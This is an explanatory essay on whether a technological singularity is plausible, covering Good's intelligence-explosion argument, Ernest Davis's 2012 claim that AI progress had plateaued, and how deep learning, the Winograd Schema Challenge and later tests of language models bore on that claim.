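# Is a technological singularity plausible? Software plateaus, the state of AI research and the evidence on timing

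## What a singularity is and what the argument for one assumes

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history in the 1950s, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later reported. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the present usage to a 1983 opinion article by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

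Most of the debate concerns one mechanism that might produce a singularity, the intelligence explosion. This is a rapid, escalating rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Some economists use the term more strictly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for the case in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects that to happen literally, and he treats infinity in a model as a sign that the model stops matching reality at some earlier date. A finite rise that ended far above human ability would still be an explosion in the looser sense.

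### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would not need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

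In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a singularity as essentially the arrival of superhuman intelligence, whatever the route. He listed four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He argued that existing models of the future stop working past that point because the change is as large as the one that separates humans from other animals. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a world without a singularity, in which hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and people would live in a golden age that was also an end of progress.

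In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) started from trends in information technology that he held to be exponential, above all the falling price of computation. He expects growth rates to stay finite but become so high that the curve looks vertical to an unenhanced human, and he expects people to merge with their technology instead of falling behind it. In his questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil expects the hardware and software of human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He dates the singularity to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. The 2045 date is weakly supported. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, objects that nothing connects a billionfold surplus with any particular event, and that the figure might at best give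 a latest date for some disruption.

These three versions are easy to confuse, but in their strong forms they conflict, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog (2007). If nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, as Vinge held, then nobody can extend Kurzweil's curves past the point when such minds arrive. Good's feedback loop would also break the curves, because progress would then move at the speed of machines. Evidence for one version therefore does not support the others. A long record of cheaper computation, for example, supports Kurzweil's trend but has little bearing on whether Good's loop would run. Chalmers takes Good's mechanism as the core meaning of "singularity", and it is also the easiest version to divide into premises that researchers can examine one at a time.

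### Good's argument in five steps

Good needed only two sentences. Spelt out, the argument makes five claims:

1. AI becomes able to do most AI research.
2. Better AI speeds up that research.
3. The gain from each improvement outweighs the rising difficulty of new discoveries.
4. No scarce input or delay stops the loop.
5. All this happens quickly.

Good's definition supplies the first two claims. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at AI research, so the research improves once the machine exists. That reasoning supports expecting one better machine, but it doesn't establish how hard the machine after that will be to design, or whether the chips, electricity and data for building it will be available. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without addressing either question. Cunningham and colleagues quote the same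 sentence and reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck.

Chalmers, who is sympathetic to the argument, turned the gap into an explicit premise. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also showed how it might fail. Suppose that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains would never compound to more than about 21% above the starting point, so there would be no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems turn out to be no better at design.

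Good guessed at how hard it would be to get from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because it is easier to produce human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no data for this figure. It matters because a loop of self-improvement is much more likely to succeed if a large gain in ability doubles the cost than if it multiplies the cost by a thousand.

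AI research depends on scarce inputs as well as ideas, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers that somebody has to manufacture. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, roughly the time it takes to train a new AI system. Chip production has the longest, because it involves building factories. A loop in software alone could run quickly but still be short of hardware, while a loop that included chip production would ease the shortage more slowly.

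Good did not estimate how fast the explosion itself would be. Chalmers claims only that the step from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence would happen within decades, though he adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable. His whole argument also assumes there are no "defeaters", by which he means disasters, unwillingness and active prevention. Good's argument is about what AI systems would be able to do, so a forecast must also allow for what people let them do.

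### Four developments that need not come together

Chalmers uses "human-level AI" to mean AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The average human cannot do AI research, so an AI could meet this definition and run an office competently without being able to do AI research.

Automated AI research means that AI systems do the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from "automatability", the point at which AI could match human researchers at equal cost, because laboratories might still employ people after that point due to regulation or slow adoption. Even full automation is not necessarily recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design better AI, which then contributes more to the next design. For example, a company's AI might do all its research on speech recognition and produce an excellent speech recognizer. Since the recognizer can't do research,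 the company would start the next round with the same AI researcher as before.

Recursive self-improvement can occur without self-sustaining acceleration. Ord uses the term for cases ranging from people still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the gains soon dwindle. His early examples include a 2016 AI system that found better optimization algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Such savings make the next system somewhat cheaper to build, and the pace of progress may rise once and then settle.

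Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, which requires AI progress to keep speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. Otherwise, acceleration caused by companies hiring more researchers and buying more chips could be mistaken for a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loop was still too weak to meet this condition in September 2026, though it appeared to be strengthening.

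The order given here is also not the only possible one. Chalmers observes that a system far below human level overall could start the process if it could design systems better than itself. In 2010 he did not think it obvious that such a system would exist.

### What researchers measure

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples or tasks through the model and repeatedly changes the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the output. Inference means running the finished model. Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them or carry out research experiments, and a shortage for any of these uses can delay progress.

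Better methods can substitute for some of the compute used in training. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so if a new method halves the compute, efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, based on the compute needed to match the performance that GPT-2, an early language model, reached in training.

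Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a trained model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as several hundred programming problems, with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a limited range of subjects and difficulty, so two broader measures have become common.

The research organization METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Cunningham and colleagues,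 who use the ECI in their calculation, warn that both measures have flaws. Neither directly measures how much a model adds to AI research.

### Three paths of growth

Suppose some measure of AI ability is 1 today and will be 2 in a year. Here are three ways it might continue.

| Year | Slowing | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
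| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |

On the slowing path, ability rises by the same amount each year, so annual growth falls from 100% to 50%, 33% and then 25%. On the exponential path, it doubles every year. On the fastest path, the yearly multiplier rises from two to three, four and then five. All three paths reach the same level after one year, which is one reason a short record of progress is poor evidence about what comes next.

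The word "slowing" can mislead because it refers here to percentage growth. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 counts as slowing because its percentage growth keeps falling, even though each year adds more than the year before. A feedback loop that fizzles in this technical sense could still improve AI a great deal.

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any date, as in the last column of the table. Chalmers quotes a 1996 example from Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and he shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation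 time shrinks towards zero. Physical limits would stop the growth before it became infinite, as Chalmers grants.

Whether growth is accelerating also depends on how it is measured, so a claim that AI is accelerating is incomplete without a stated measure. If one counts doublings instead of the quantity itself, the exponential column becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a straight line. Chalmers makes the general point that an argument for an explosion that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it.

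### Two separate doubts

Good's argument can fail either before or after the loop starts. AI may stall before it can do the research. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued along these lines in 2012, saying that AI software tends to stop improving well below human ability. Alternatively, AI may become an excellent researcher but the loop may still die out, because discoveries get harder faster than the researcher gets better, or because compute or another input runs short.

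Evidence on one doubt seldom settles the other. Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed because nobody built the machine. That failure counts against his confidence that AI would soon be able to do the research, but it doesn't show what would happen once it could. Similarly, a model that matched the best human researchers would answer Davis's doubt, but the next discovery might still take more effort than the last one saved.

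## Ernest Davis's argument from the state of the art

Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who has worked since the 1980s on getting computers to reason about ordinary physical situations. In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), he argued that the achievements of AI research gave little reason to expect a singularity soon. One catalogue lists the essay as Davis (2012), his own copy is dated October 2013, and *ACM Ubiquity*, an online magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published it in October 2014. The essay's test results come from conference papers of 2010 and 2011.

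The essay was part of a symposium. Its editor, Andersen (2014), explains in *ACM Ubiquity's Singularity Symposium* that he asked several people for their views because he could not get a clear and concise account of whether the singularity would happen, or when. The other contributors wrote about human enhancement, exponential technology, competition between computers and people, and the possibility of an "unintelligent" singularity. Davis kept to the one aspect on which he felt able to claim expertise, which was what AI programs could do and how hard it would be to bring them up to human level. His essay therefore bears mainly on the first claim in Good's argument, that AI will become able to do most AI research.

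Davis defined AI as the study of getting computers to do mental tasks that people do easily, often without conscious thought, but that are extremely hard to program. His main examples were vision, natural language (the language people ordinarily speak and write) and "real-world reasoning", meaning drawing ordinary conclusions about physical and everyday situations from general knowledge. He anticipated the objection that a field defined by what computers do badly will always make computers look bad. He replied that these abilities would at least be an asset to a superintelligent computer, even if it could manage without them, so progress on them matters to a forecast.

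### Scores from 2010 and 2011

Some programs already worked well. Computers converted clearly printed text into electronic text with very few errors, cash machines read handwritten cheques, and dictation software had an error rate of 1–5% in favourable conditions. Programs did as well as human experts or better on some medical images. An autonomous vehicle had crossed the United States in 1998, although Davis noted that the vision problem was easier than it sounds, because the vehicle mostly had to detect the edges of the road, lane markers and other vehicles.

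To show how far other programs were from human ability, Davis chose four projects from leading conferences and described them as representative of the best current work. Their results use two standard measures, precision and recall. Suppose a collection contains 20 photographs of owls, and a program labels 10 photographs as owls, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, because 8 of its 10 selections are correct, and its recall is 40%, because it found 8 of the 20 owls. A program that selects only the clearest cases can have high precision but low recall, while one that labels everything an owl has perfect recall but poor precision.

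The program in the first project had to find the main parts of a bird's body in a picture and say whether the bird was a duck, heron, hawk, owl or songbird. Davis reported a precision of about 50% for the parts and about 40% for the category. Farrell and colleagues (2011), in *Birdlets*, had designed their method to learn fine distinctions from relatively few training examples, so the task was difficult partly by design. A later program was approaching expert human performance at identifying bird species before the essay appeared in print, according to *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets* (2014).

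In the second project, a program searched for images that matched short phrases, and its success varied widely from phrase to phrase. Davis compared the phrases at 50% recall, the point at which the program had found half of the true matches. Precision at that point was 100% for "horse and rider jumping" and about 85% for "person riding bicycle". It was below 5% for a person drinking from a bottle, a person lying on a sofa and a dog lying on a sofa, so the program made more than 19 wrong selections for every right one.

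Those low figures come from the hardest part of the search. *Recognition Using Visual Phrases* (Sadeghi and Farhadi, 2011) also reported average precision, which averages the precision over all levels of recall. The three weak phrases scored between 0.235 and 0.279, against 0.870 for the jumping horse and rider. Precision was below 5% past the halfway point, so for the average to reach about 0.25, nearly half of the program's more confident selections must have been right.

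The third task was coreference resolution, working out whether two phrases refer to the same thing. In "Angela Merkel landed on Monday and the chancellor left on Tuesday", for example, a reader assumes that "Angela Merkel" and "the chancellor" are the same person. Davis reported that a leading program's results ranged from 82% recall with 90% precision to 40% recall with 50% precision, depending on the source of the text and the grammatical type of the phrases.

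The fourth was event extraction. Given the sentence "Bob Cole was killed in France today", a program had to recognise "killed" as the word that signals a death, pick out Bob Cole and France as the things involved, and label them as victim and place. There were 33 types of event. The scores here are F-scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

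This average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two figures. The owl program above, with 80% precision and 40% recall, would get an F-score of 53%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. The event program scored 56.9% for the signal words, 43.8% for the things involved and 39.0% for their roles.

*Can Document Selection Help Semi-supervised Learning* (Liao and Grishman, 2011) addresses a shortage of training data. People had to label the examples by hand, and the few hundred labelled documents available for most such tasks were often too few. Liao and Grishman therefore had a program gather related documents and use them to train itself further. In a thesis on the same subject, Liao also noted that most systems looked only at the phrase or sentence around a word, which was sometimes too little to determine what kind of event the word referred to.

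Davis said that people do all these tasks easily and with essentially 100% accuracy, but he cited no measurements of human performance. The claim is more convincing for some of the tasks than for others. Anyone can see that a dog is lying on a sofa, but Liao and Grishman called assigning every event in a news article to one of 33 types tedious and labour-intensive, and careful people might well disagree about borderline cases. Even so, the gap between programs and people was very large.

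### The plateau claim

Davis argued that success rates on such tasks generally reach a plateau, often well below 100%, after which progress is "extremely slow and difficult". This is a stronger claim than that scores are low, which would show only that researchers had work left to do. Once progress has slowed, he wrote, a 3% improvement, such as a rise from 60% to 62%, is noteworthy. Researchers would spend months achieving it, applying half a dozen new techniques to a vast new data set with immense amounts of computing power. He called a 5% improvement remarkable and a 10% improvement spectacular.

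Davis gave no record of scores over time for any of the four tasks, so a reader cannot check his claim of a plateau against his examples. One of the tasks, phrase recognition, could not have reached a plateau, because Sadeghi and Farhadi had just created the first collection of images for testing it. They trained each phrase detector on at most 50 matching images. On 15 of the 17 phrases, the new detectors did better, often by a wide margin, than a method that found the objects separately and then worked out how they were related. For "horse and rider jumping", average precision rose from 0.035 to 0.870. The weak results in this first attempt show how hard some phrases were, but they do not show that progress on them had stopped.

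The plateau claim therefore rests on Davis's knowledge of the field. That knowledge is some evidence for the claim, since a researcher who has followed these areas for decades sees many results that never fit into a short essay. But his own example is consistent with considerable progress. If a program starts at 60% and each improvement raises its score in the same proportion as the rise from 60% to 62%, fifteen improvements would take it to about 98%. At six months each, they would take seven and a half years. Predicting a lasting barrier requires the further assumption that the gains become smaller or rarer as scores rise. Davis evidently believed this, but he gave no figures for it.

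Davis added that the four tasks were narrow and that programs did worse outside them. No program could watch a film or read a short story and then answer questions about what was happening. He thought that, given the state of the art at the time, it would be unreasonable even to attempt this, and that nobody had a meaningful way to measure how well a program had succeeded.

### Eclipses and milk

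Davis thought real-world reasoning was among the hardest things to automate, and he introduced it through Wolfram Alpha, an online system that answers factual questions by combining a large store of data with formulas. It could give the distance between Jupiter and Mars on 16 July 1604 within seconds. It could not answer three questions that he considered much simpler:

1. "When is the next sunrise over crater Aristarchus?" Aristarchus is on the Moon. To answer, one has to realise that the Sun rises there too, and then work out when sunlight will next reach the crater.
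2. "To an astronomer near Polaris, which is brighter, the sun or Sirius?" The Sun outshines Sirius in our sky only because it is so close. Seen from Polaris, hundreds of light years away, the two are at nearly the same distance, so Sirius, which gives off far more light, looks brighter.
3. "Is there ever a lunar eclipse one day and a solar eclipse the next?" A lunar eclipse needs a full moon, with the Earth between the Sun and the Moon. A solar eclipse needs a new moon, with the Moon between the Sun and the Earth. The Moon takes about two weeks to get from one position to the other, so the answer is no.

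According to Davis, Wolfram Alpha already had the facts and formulas needed to answer these questions but could not combine them. He guessed that its programmers could add support for the first two types of question in a few hours, but there would still be endless others that nobody had thought of. The third is the easiest for a person and the hardest to automate, because it asks what is true at all times. A program that calculates the Moon's position on a given date could check one date after another without ever establishing that the answer is "never".

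The gap between people and programs was wider on everyday questions. People know that a milk bottle is empty if they can see through it, because milk is opaque. They know that if the milk from a bottle makes an empty pitcher overflow, the bottle is bigger than the pitcher. They also know that someone who may have poured bleach into a glass of milk cannot avoid any bleach by drinking carefully, because the two liquids mix. Davis wrote that no program could answer questions about these situations or countless similar ones, and that more than fifty years of research on common sense had brought only very limited progress.

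Davis had worked on these problems himself. In 2008 he published a 39-page study of pouring liquids, with an 18-page appendix, and in 2011 a 47-page study of how a box works. His experience is good evidence of how much hidden knowledge such questions involve. But much of his field tried to write that knowledge down in formal logic, and slow progress with that approach is weaker evidence about methods that learn from examples.

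### Why language and vision depend on real-world reasoning

Davis argued that failure at real-world reasoning also limits performance on other tasks, and he used Winograd schemas to show this for language. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, where the difference changes what an ambiguous word refers to. His example was "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full" and the same sentence ending in "empty". "It" refers to the cup in the first sentence and the bottle in the second.

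The grammar is identical in both sentences, so it gives no clue. A program that always linked "it" to the nearest noun would choose the cup both times and get one of the two right, no better than guessing. A person gets both right by knowing that pouring takes liquid out of one container and puts it into another. In 2012, Davis, Hector Levesque and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made up of such pairs. AI systems later passed it, as Davis and four co-authors acknowledged in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023).

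Davis granted that simple rules can settle many ambiguities, but he argued that a substantial fraction need an understanding of the subject. He thought this explained which language programs had succeeded. Search engines essentially match words in the query with words in documents. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, found stored sentences that fitted the form of the question. He admired the discovery that such techniques could work for *Jeopardy!* but did not expect them to extend to understanding text more broadly.

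Davis's example for vision was a photograph of the television cook Julia Child's kitchen. The metal sink looks like a flat plate, and a viewer recognises it partly from the tap and partly from knowing what kitchen counters are like. The viewer also infers that a table is under the tablecloth, and can tell which doors swing open and which drawers pull out. Such knowledge is rarely needed for a picture of one object in the middle of the frame, but it is often needed for complex images. It would be essential for explaining a film scene such as the horse's head scene in *The Godfather*.

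These examples show that people use background knowledge, but not how much of it a program needs. Sadeghi and Farhadi's program learned "person riding horse" as a single visual pattern, without any knowledge of riding. It also adjusted its confidence in each object according to what it had detected nearby, so a probable sofa made it more confident that it had found a dog lying on a sofa. Adding phrases such as "person riding horse" to this procedure raised average precision for all eight kinds of object tested, with the largest gain for horses, from 0.440 to 0.485. The program thus got some of the benefit of context from statistical patterns alone. Davis allowed for such successes when he wrote that programs do well to the extent that they can avoid real-world reasoning, but he did not establish how far they could avoid it.

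### The argument in numbered premises

Davis did not set out his argument formally. The reconstruction below labels each premise by the kind of claim it is.

1. On most vision and language tasks, even narrow ones, the best programs perform far below people. (Observation, with important exceptions that Davis lists.)
2. Performance on such tasks tends to level off below human ability, and further gains are slow and costly. (Observation from experience, without a record of scores.)
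3. On open-ended tasks, programs come nowhere near people unless surface features are enough. (Observation.)
4. Researchers have automated only a tiny fraction of real-world reasoning. (Observation, though Davis says the fraction is hard to measure meaningfully.)
5. Almost all sophisticated language tasks and many vision tasks need real-world reasoning. (Generalisation from examples.)
6. More computing power, more data and gradual improvements to existing techniques are very unlikely to change this radically. (Extrapolation.)
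7. No conceptual breakthrough will change it soon. (Assumption, which Davis does not assert.)
8. A singularity would require something like human real-world understanding. (Judgement about what science and technology demand, which Davis thinks likely but not certain.)

Conclusion: a singularity is not imminent.

Davis left premise 7 out of the essay because he would not commit himself to it. He wrote that conceptual breakthroughs might "entirely transform the state of the art", but he saw no way to guess how likely they were. He called premise 6 debatable and said the unknowns were too great for a useful debate. He found "little justification" for believing that the limitations would last beyond a couple of decades, and "even less justification" for believing that researchers would overcome them by then. He compared the attempt to reach human-level ability to fusion reactors and the search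 for extraterrestrial intelligence, as a high-risk undertaking with a high potential reward.

His statements of the conclusion also differ in strength. In the introduction he says that the state of the art does not suggest that a singularity will come in the near future. In the abstract he makes the stronger claim that the evidence suggests superhuman general intelligence is "not imminent". The weaker claim requires only the absence of good evidence for a singularity, and premises 1 to 5 provide most of the support for it. The stronger claim is a forecast, so it also requires premises 6 and 7.

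### From separate tasks to general ability

The four projects are a poor sample for judging whether AI software in general falls short. Davis had defined AI as the study of tasks that are hard for computers, so low scores were likely from the start. Once computers can do a task well, it tends to stop counting as hard, and the remaining tasks look as difficult as ever. The printed-text readers and medical programs that he listed as exceptions show that some software did reach human level, but readers cannot tell from the essay how often that happened.

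Averaging the scores would not have helped either, because they do not measure a single underlying quantity. A program that identifies 40% of birds correctly, for example, does not have 40% of human intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) reports that Davis later disagreed with the claim, which he attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that intelligence has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value".

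Davis's argument is much stronger if real-world reasoning is a necessary part of general ability. A machine that cannot tell whether a transparent milk bottle is empty lacks an ability that every scientist has, however well it performs on other tasks. One clear failure of this kind is then enough to show that the machine lacks general ability, without averaging its performance across tasks. On this reading, the evidence from 2012 strongly supports the claim that no program at the time was close to general intelligence.

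The same reading makes the long-term forecast less secure. Suppose AI has an even chance of reaching human level on each of ten tasks by some date. If the obstacles are unrelated, the chance that it does so on all ten is about one in a thousand. If the only obstacle to all ten is the same missing ability, the chance is one in two. Davis traced many failures to one cause, which is a good reason to expect slow progress until somebody deals with that cause, but also a reason to think progress might then be fast in many areas at once.

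Davis said that "anyone doing research in the field takes" his description of the state of the art as given. That may have been true of the scores, but not all researchers shared his outlook. In 2011 a computing researcher at Imperial College London kept a web page, *Singularity Indicators*, of news items that reinforced the researcher's view that technological progress was accelerating. Such a list would leave out failures, so it is weak evidence of acceleration, but it does show that someone following the same field in the same years could expect something quite different.

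Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether human-level AI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. Premises 6 and 7 fit that description. Two people could accept every score in the essay and still disagree about whether larger data sets or a new idea would change them. Davis wrote that the present gives poor information about the future but is all the information we have. But information about the past was also available, and a record of how fast each score had been rising, and why, would have tested his forecast better than the scores themselves.

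## What became of the plateaus Davis described

Davis says he wrote the essay in May 2012, more than two years before it was published, and image recognition changed in the meantime. In the ImageNet contest of autumn 2012, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. The winner was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units that learns from examples how strongly to connect them. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it with many layers, which is what "deep" means in "deep learning". All five of its guesses were wrong for about 15% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

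Davis later gave up the plateau claim. On his website he quoted his sentence about software levelling off considerably below human abilities and added "Oh well." He still thought other parts of the essay, especially the three astronomy questions, had "some more years or decades of life in them".

### Birds, coreference and stories

Of the four projects in the essay, bird recognition is the clearest case of a plateau that ended. The program that came close to expert performance by 2014 used deep convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. It had to tell species apart, a finer distinction than the five broad categories used in 2011, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, whatever limited the first program did not block progress for long.

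In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) trace systematic scoring of coreference back to two conferences in the 1990s, for which people labelled large collections of text by hand. Programs trained on such collections improved steadily but in small increments, and this approach dominated for the next decade. Davis's remark about months of labour for a couple of percentage points fits those years well. Deep learning took over the field from about 2016, and Kocijan and colleagues describe the progress as astonishing in some cases.

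Their figures are for pronouns, however, which are usually the easy part of coreference. Deciding whether "Angela Merkel" and "the chancellor" are the same person is often much harder than deciding whom "she" refers to. Event extraction is a different task with its own shortage of labelled examples, so a jump in pronoun scores is poor evidence of progress on it.

In 2012 Davis thought it unreasonable even to attempt open-ended questions about a story or a film. Ten years later he and his co-authors proposed a very similar test, in which a program would read a long document and give free-form answers to free-form questions. The task had become reasonable to attempt, but few researchers had taken it up. Of the 48 tasks tagged "common sense" in BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests for language models, only one allowed free-form answers. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that programs often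 had little idea of what was happening in a video, but they were judging the systems of the early 2020s, so their finding is too old to establish what current systems can do.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis's best-documented example is the pair of sentences about pouring milk until "it" was full or empty. Hector Levesque proposed such pairs in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Davis wrote most of the collection of pairs that summer, working an hour a day for a month at about three pairs an hour.

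The rules excluded a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic, because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. They also excluded one about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together and a program could exploit that. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing would score 50% on average. In most studies people scored between 90% and 96%.

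Some colleagues doubted from the start that success would mean much. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work it out.

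For several years no program passed the pronoun test. The only contest was held at an AI conference in 2016, with six programs and a qualifying round of 60 problems. The best program scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

The change came with pre-trained language models, neural networks that first learn to predict words in a very large body of text and that researchers can then train further for a particular task. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues further trained a model called BERT on material from Wikipedia and a set of easier pronoun problems, and reached 72.5%. The scores below, all from Kocijan and colleagues, are for the standard set of 273 sentences.

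| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules with a search for relevant knowledge | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Custom-built language model | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2, with no extra training | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, with extra training (Kocijan) | May 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, with extra training | November 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, with no extra training | 2020 | 88.3% |

Davis (2022), in *What has surprised me in computer technology*, recalls that Kocijan's email made him jump out of his seat, though he remembers the score as 75%. Until then he had been "loudly assuring everyone" that the challenge would stay unsolved until language researchers turned to knowledge-based methods. He now says he was "way overconfident". The break looks less sudden in the table than he remembers, because GPT-2 had come within two points of Kocijan's score without any special training.

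The next improvement was much larger, with the best score rising from 72.5% to 90.1% between May and November 2019. That is a gain of 24% on the proportional scale Davis used in 2012, when he called 10% spectacular. The November result came from researchers who had also built WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 problems that they hoped programs could not solve without real common sense. Paid online workers wrote the sentences, and a filter removed many that programs could solve using simple statistical clues. The best score on WinoGrande rose from 79.1% to 91.3% within about two years, close to the 94% that people achieve.

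Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark, but that it failed as a test of common sense. They have several reasons:

- Some of the sentences were too easy. One group of researchers found that simple word associations settle 37 of the 273. In a sentence about a tree falling through a roof, for instance, "repaired" goes with "roof".
- Another group blamed lenient scoring, leftover clues and overlap between the test and the training text. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly.
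- Programs that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation for the choice.
- A program may have learned something about sizes that it can use only for pronouns. The fact that a large object will not fit into a small container applies equally to a trophy in a suitcase and a quart of milk in a bottle, but success with the first does not guarantee success with the second.

The first reason cannot explain much of the result, because a program that got all 37 easy sentences right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The second is more serious for programs that researchers trained on similar problems than for GPT-3, which had no such training. Kocijan and colleagues grant that the criticism about scoring and clues did not cover models like GPT-3. However, Davis's sentences had been on the web for years, and GPT-3 may well have seen them.

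One step in Davis's 2012 argument no longer works, whatever the programs learned. He held that choosing between the bottle and the cup requires knowledge about pouring. If language models have that knowledge, learning from text has automated some real-world reasoning, which he thought would be extremely hard to automate. If they don't, sophisticated language tasks need less real-world reasoning than he supposed. Kocijan and colleagues take the second view and say it was a mistake to assume that a program must solve a problem the way people do.

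### Eclipses, pendulums and satellites

The original astronomy and milk questions have been on the web for more than a decade, together with Davis's explanations, so a correct answer from a present-day model would be weak evidence that it can reason about such things. Davis saw this problem and made up variants that nobody was likely to have written down, such as whether the Sun is ever directly overhead two hours after sunrise, and whether sunrise anywhere ever comes at 7 a.m. one day and 11 a.m. the next. He expected language models to struggle with these because the models handled negation, yes-or-no questions and words like "ever" badly.

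In August 2023 Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on new science and mathematics problems, giving it access to Wolfram Alpha, which had failed Davis's astronomy questions in 2012. Davis (2024) repeated the exercise in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* with an early version of o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 24 of 32, 48 of 53 and 18 of 20 problems in three sets, or about 86% overall. Davis judged this very much stronger than the 2023 results and compared the model's performance on these problems to that of a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and access to Wikipedia.

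Most of the remaining errors were spatial. Eight of the questions are about what an astronaut on the near or far side of the Moon sees during a solar or lunar eclipse when facing towards the Earth or the Sun. They require much the same mental picture of the Sun, Earth and Moon as the 2012 eclipse question. The model's mistakes included placing the Earth in view of an astronaut on the far side, where it is always below the horizon. The model also confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing.

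In June 2025 Davis tested three newer variants of ChatGPT on twenty problems, three of them from the earlier tests. The best variant scored about 83%, and the other two scored 65% and somewhere between 68% and 78% (Davis 2025, *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*). He wanted problems that were unlike those in textbooks and that a talented but not exceptional mathematics student could solve. Davis, who called himself a "notorious AI-skeptic", said he had tried hard to confuse the models. He concluded that the technology "has largely mastered math at this level", although twenty problems of his own choosing are a small and unsystematic sample.

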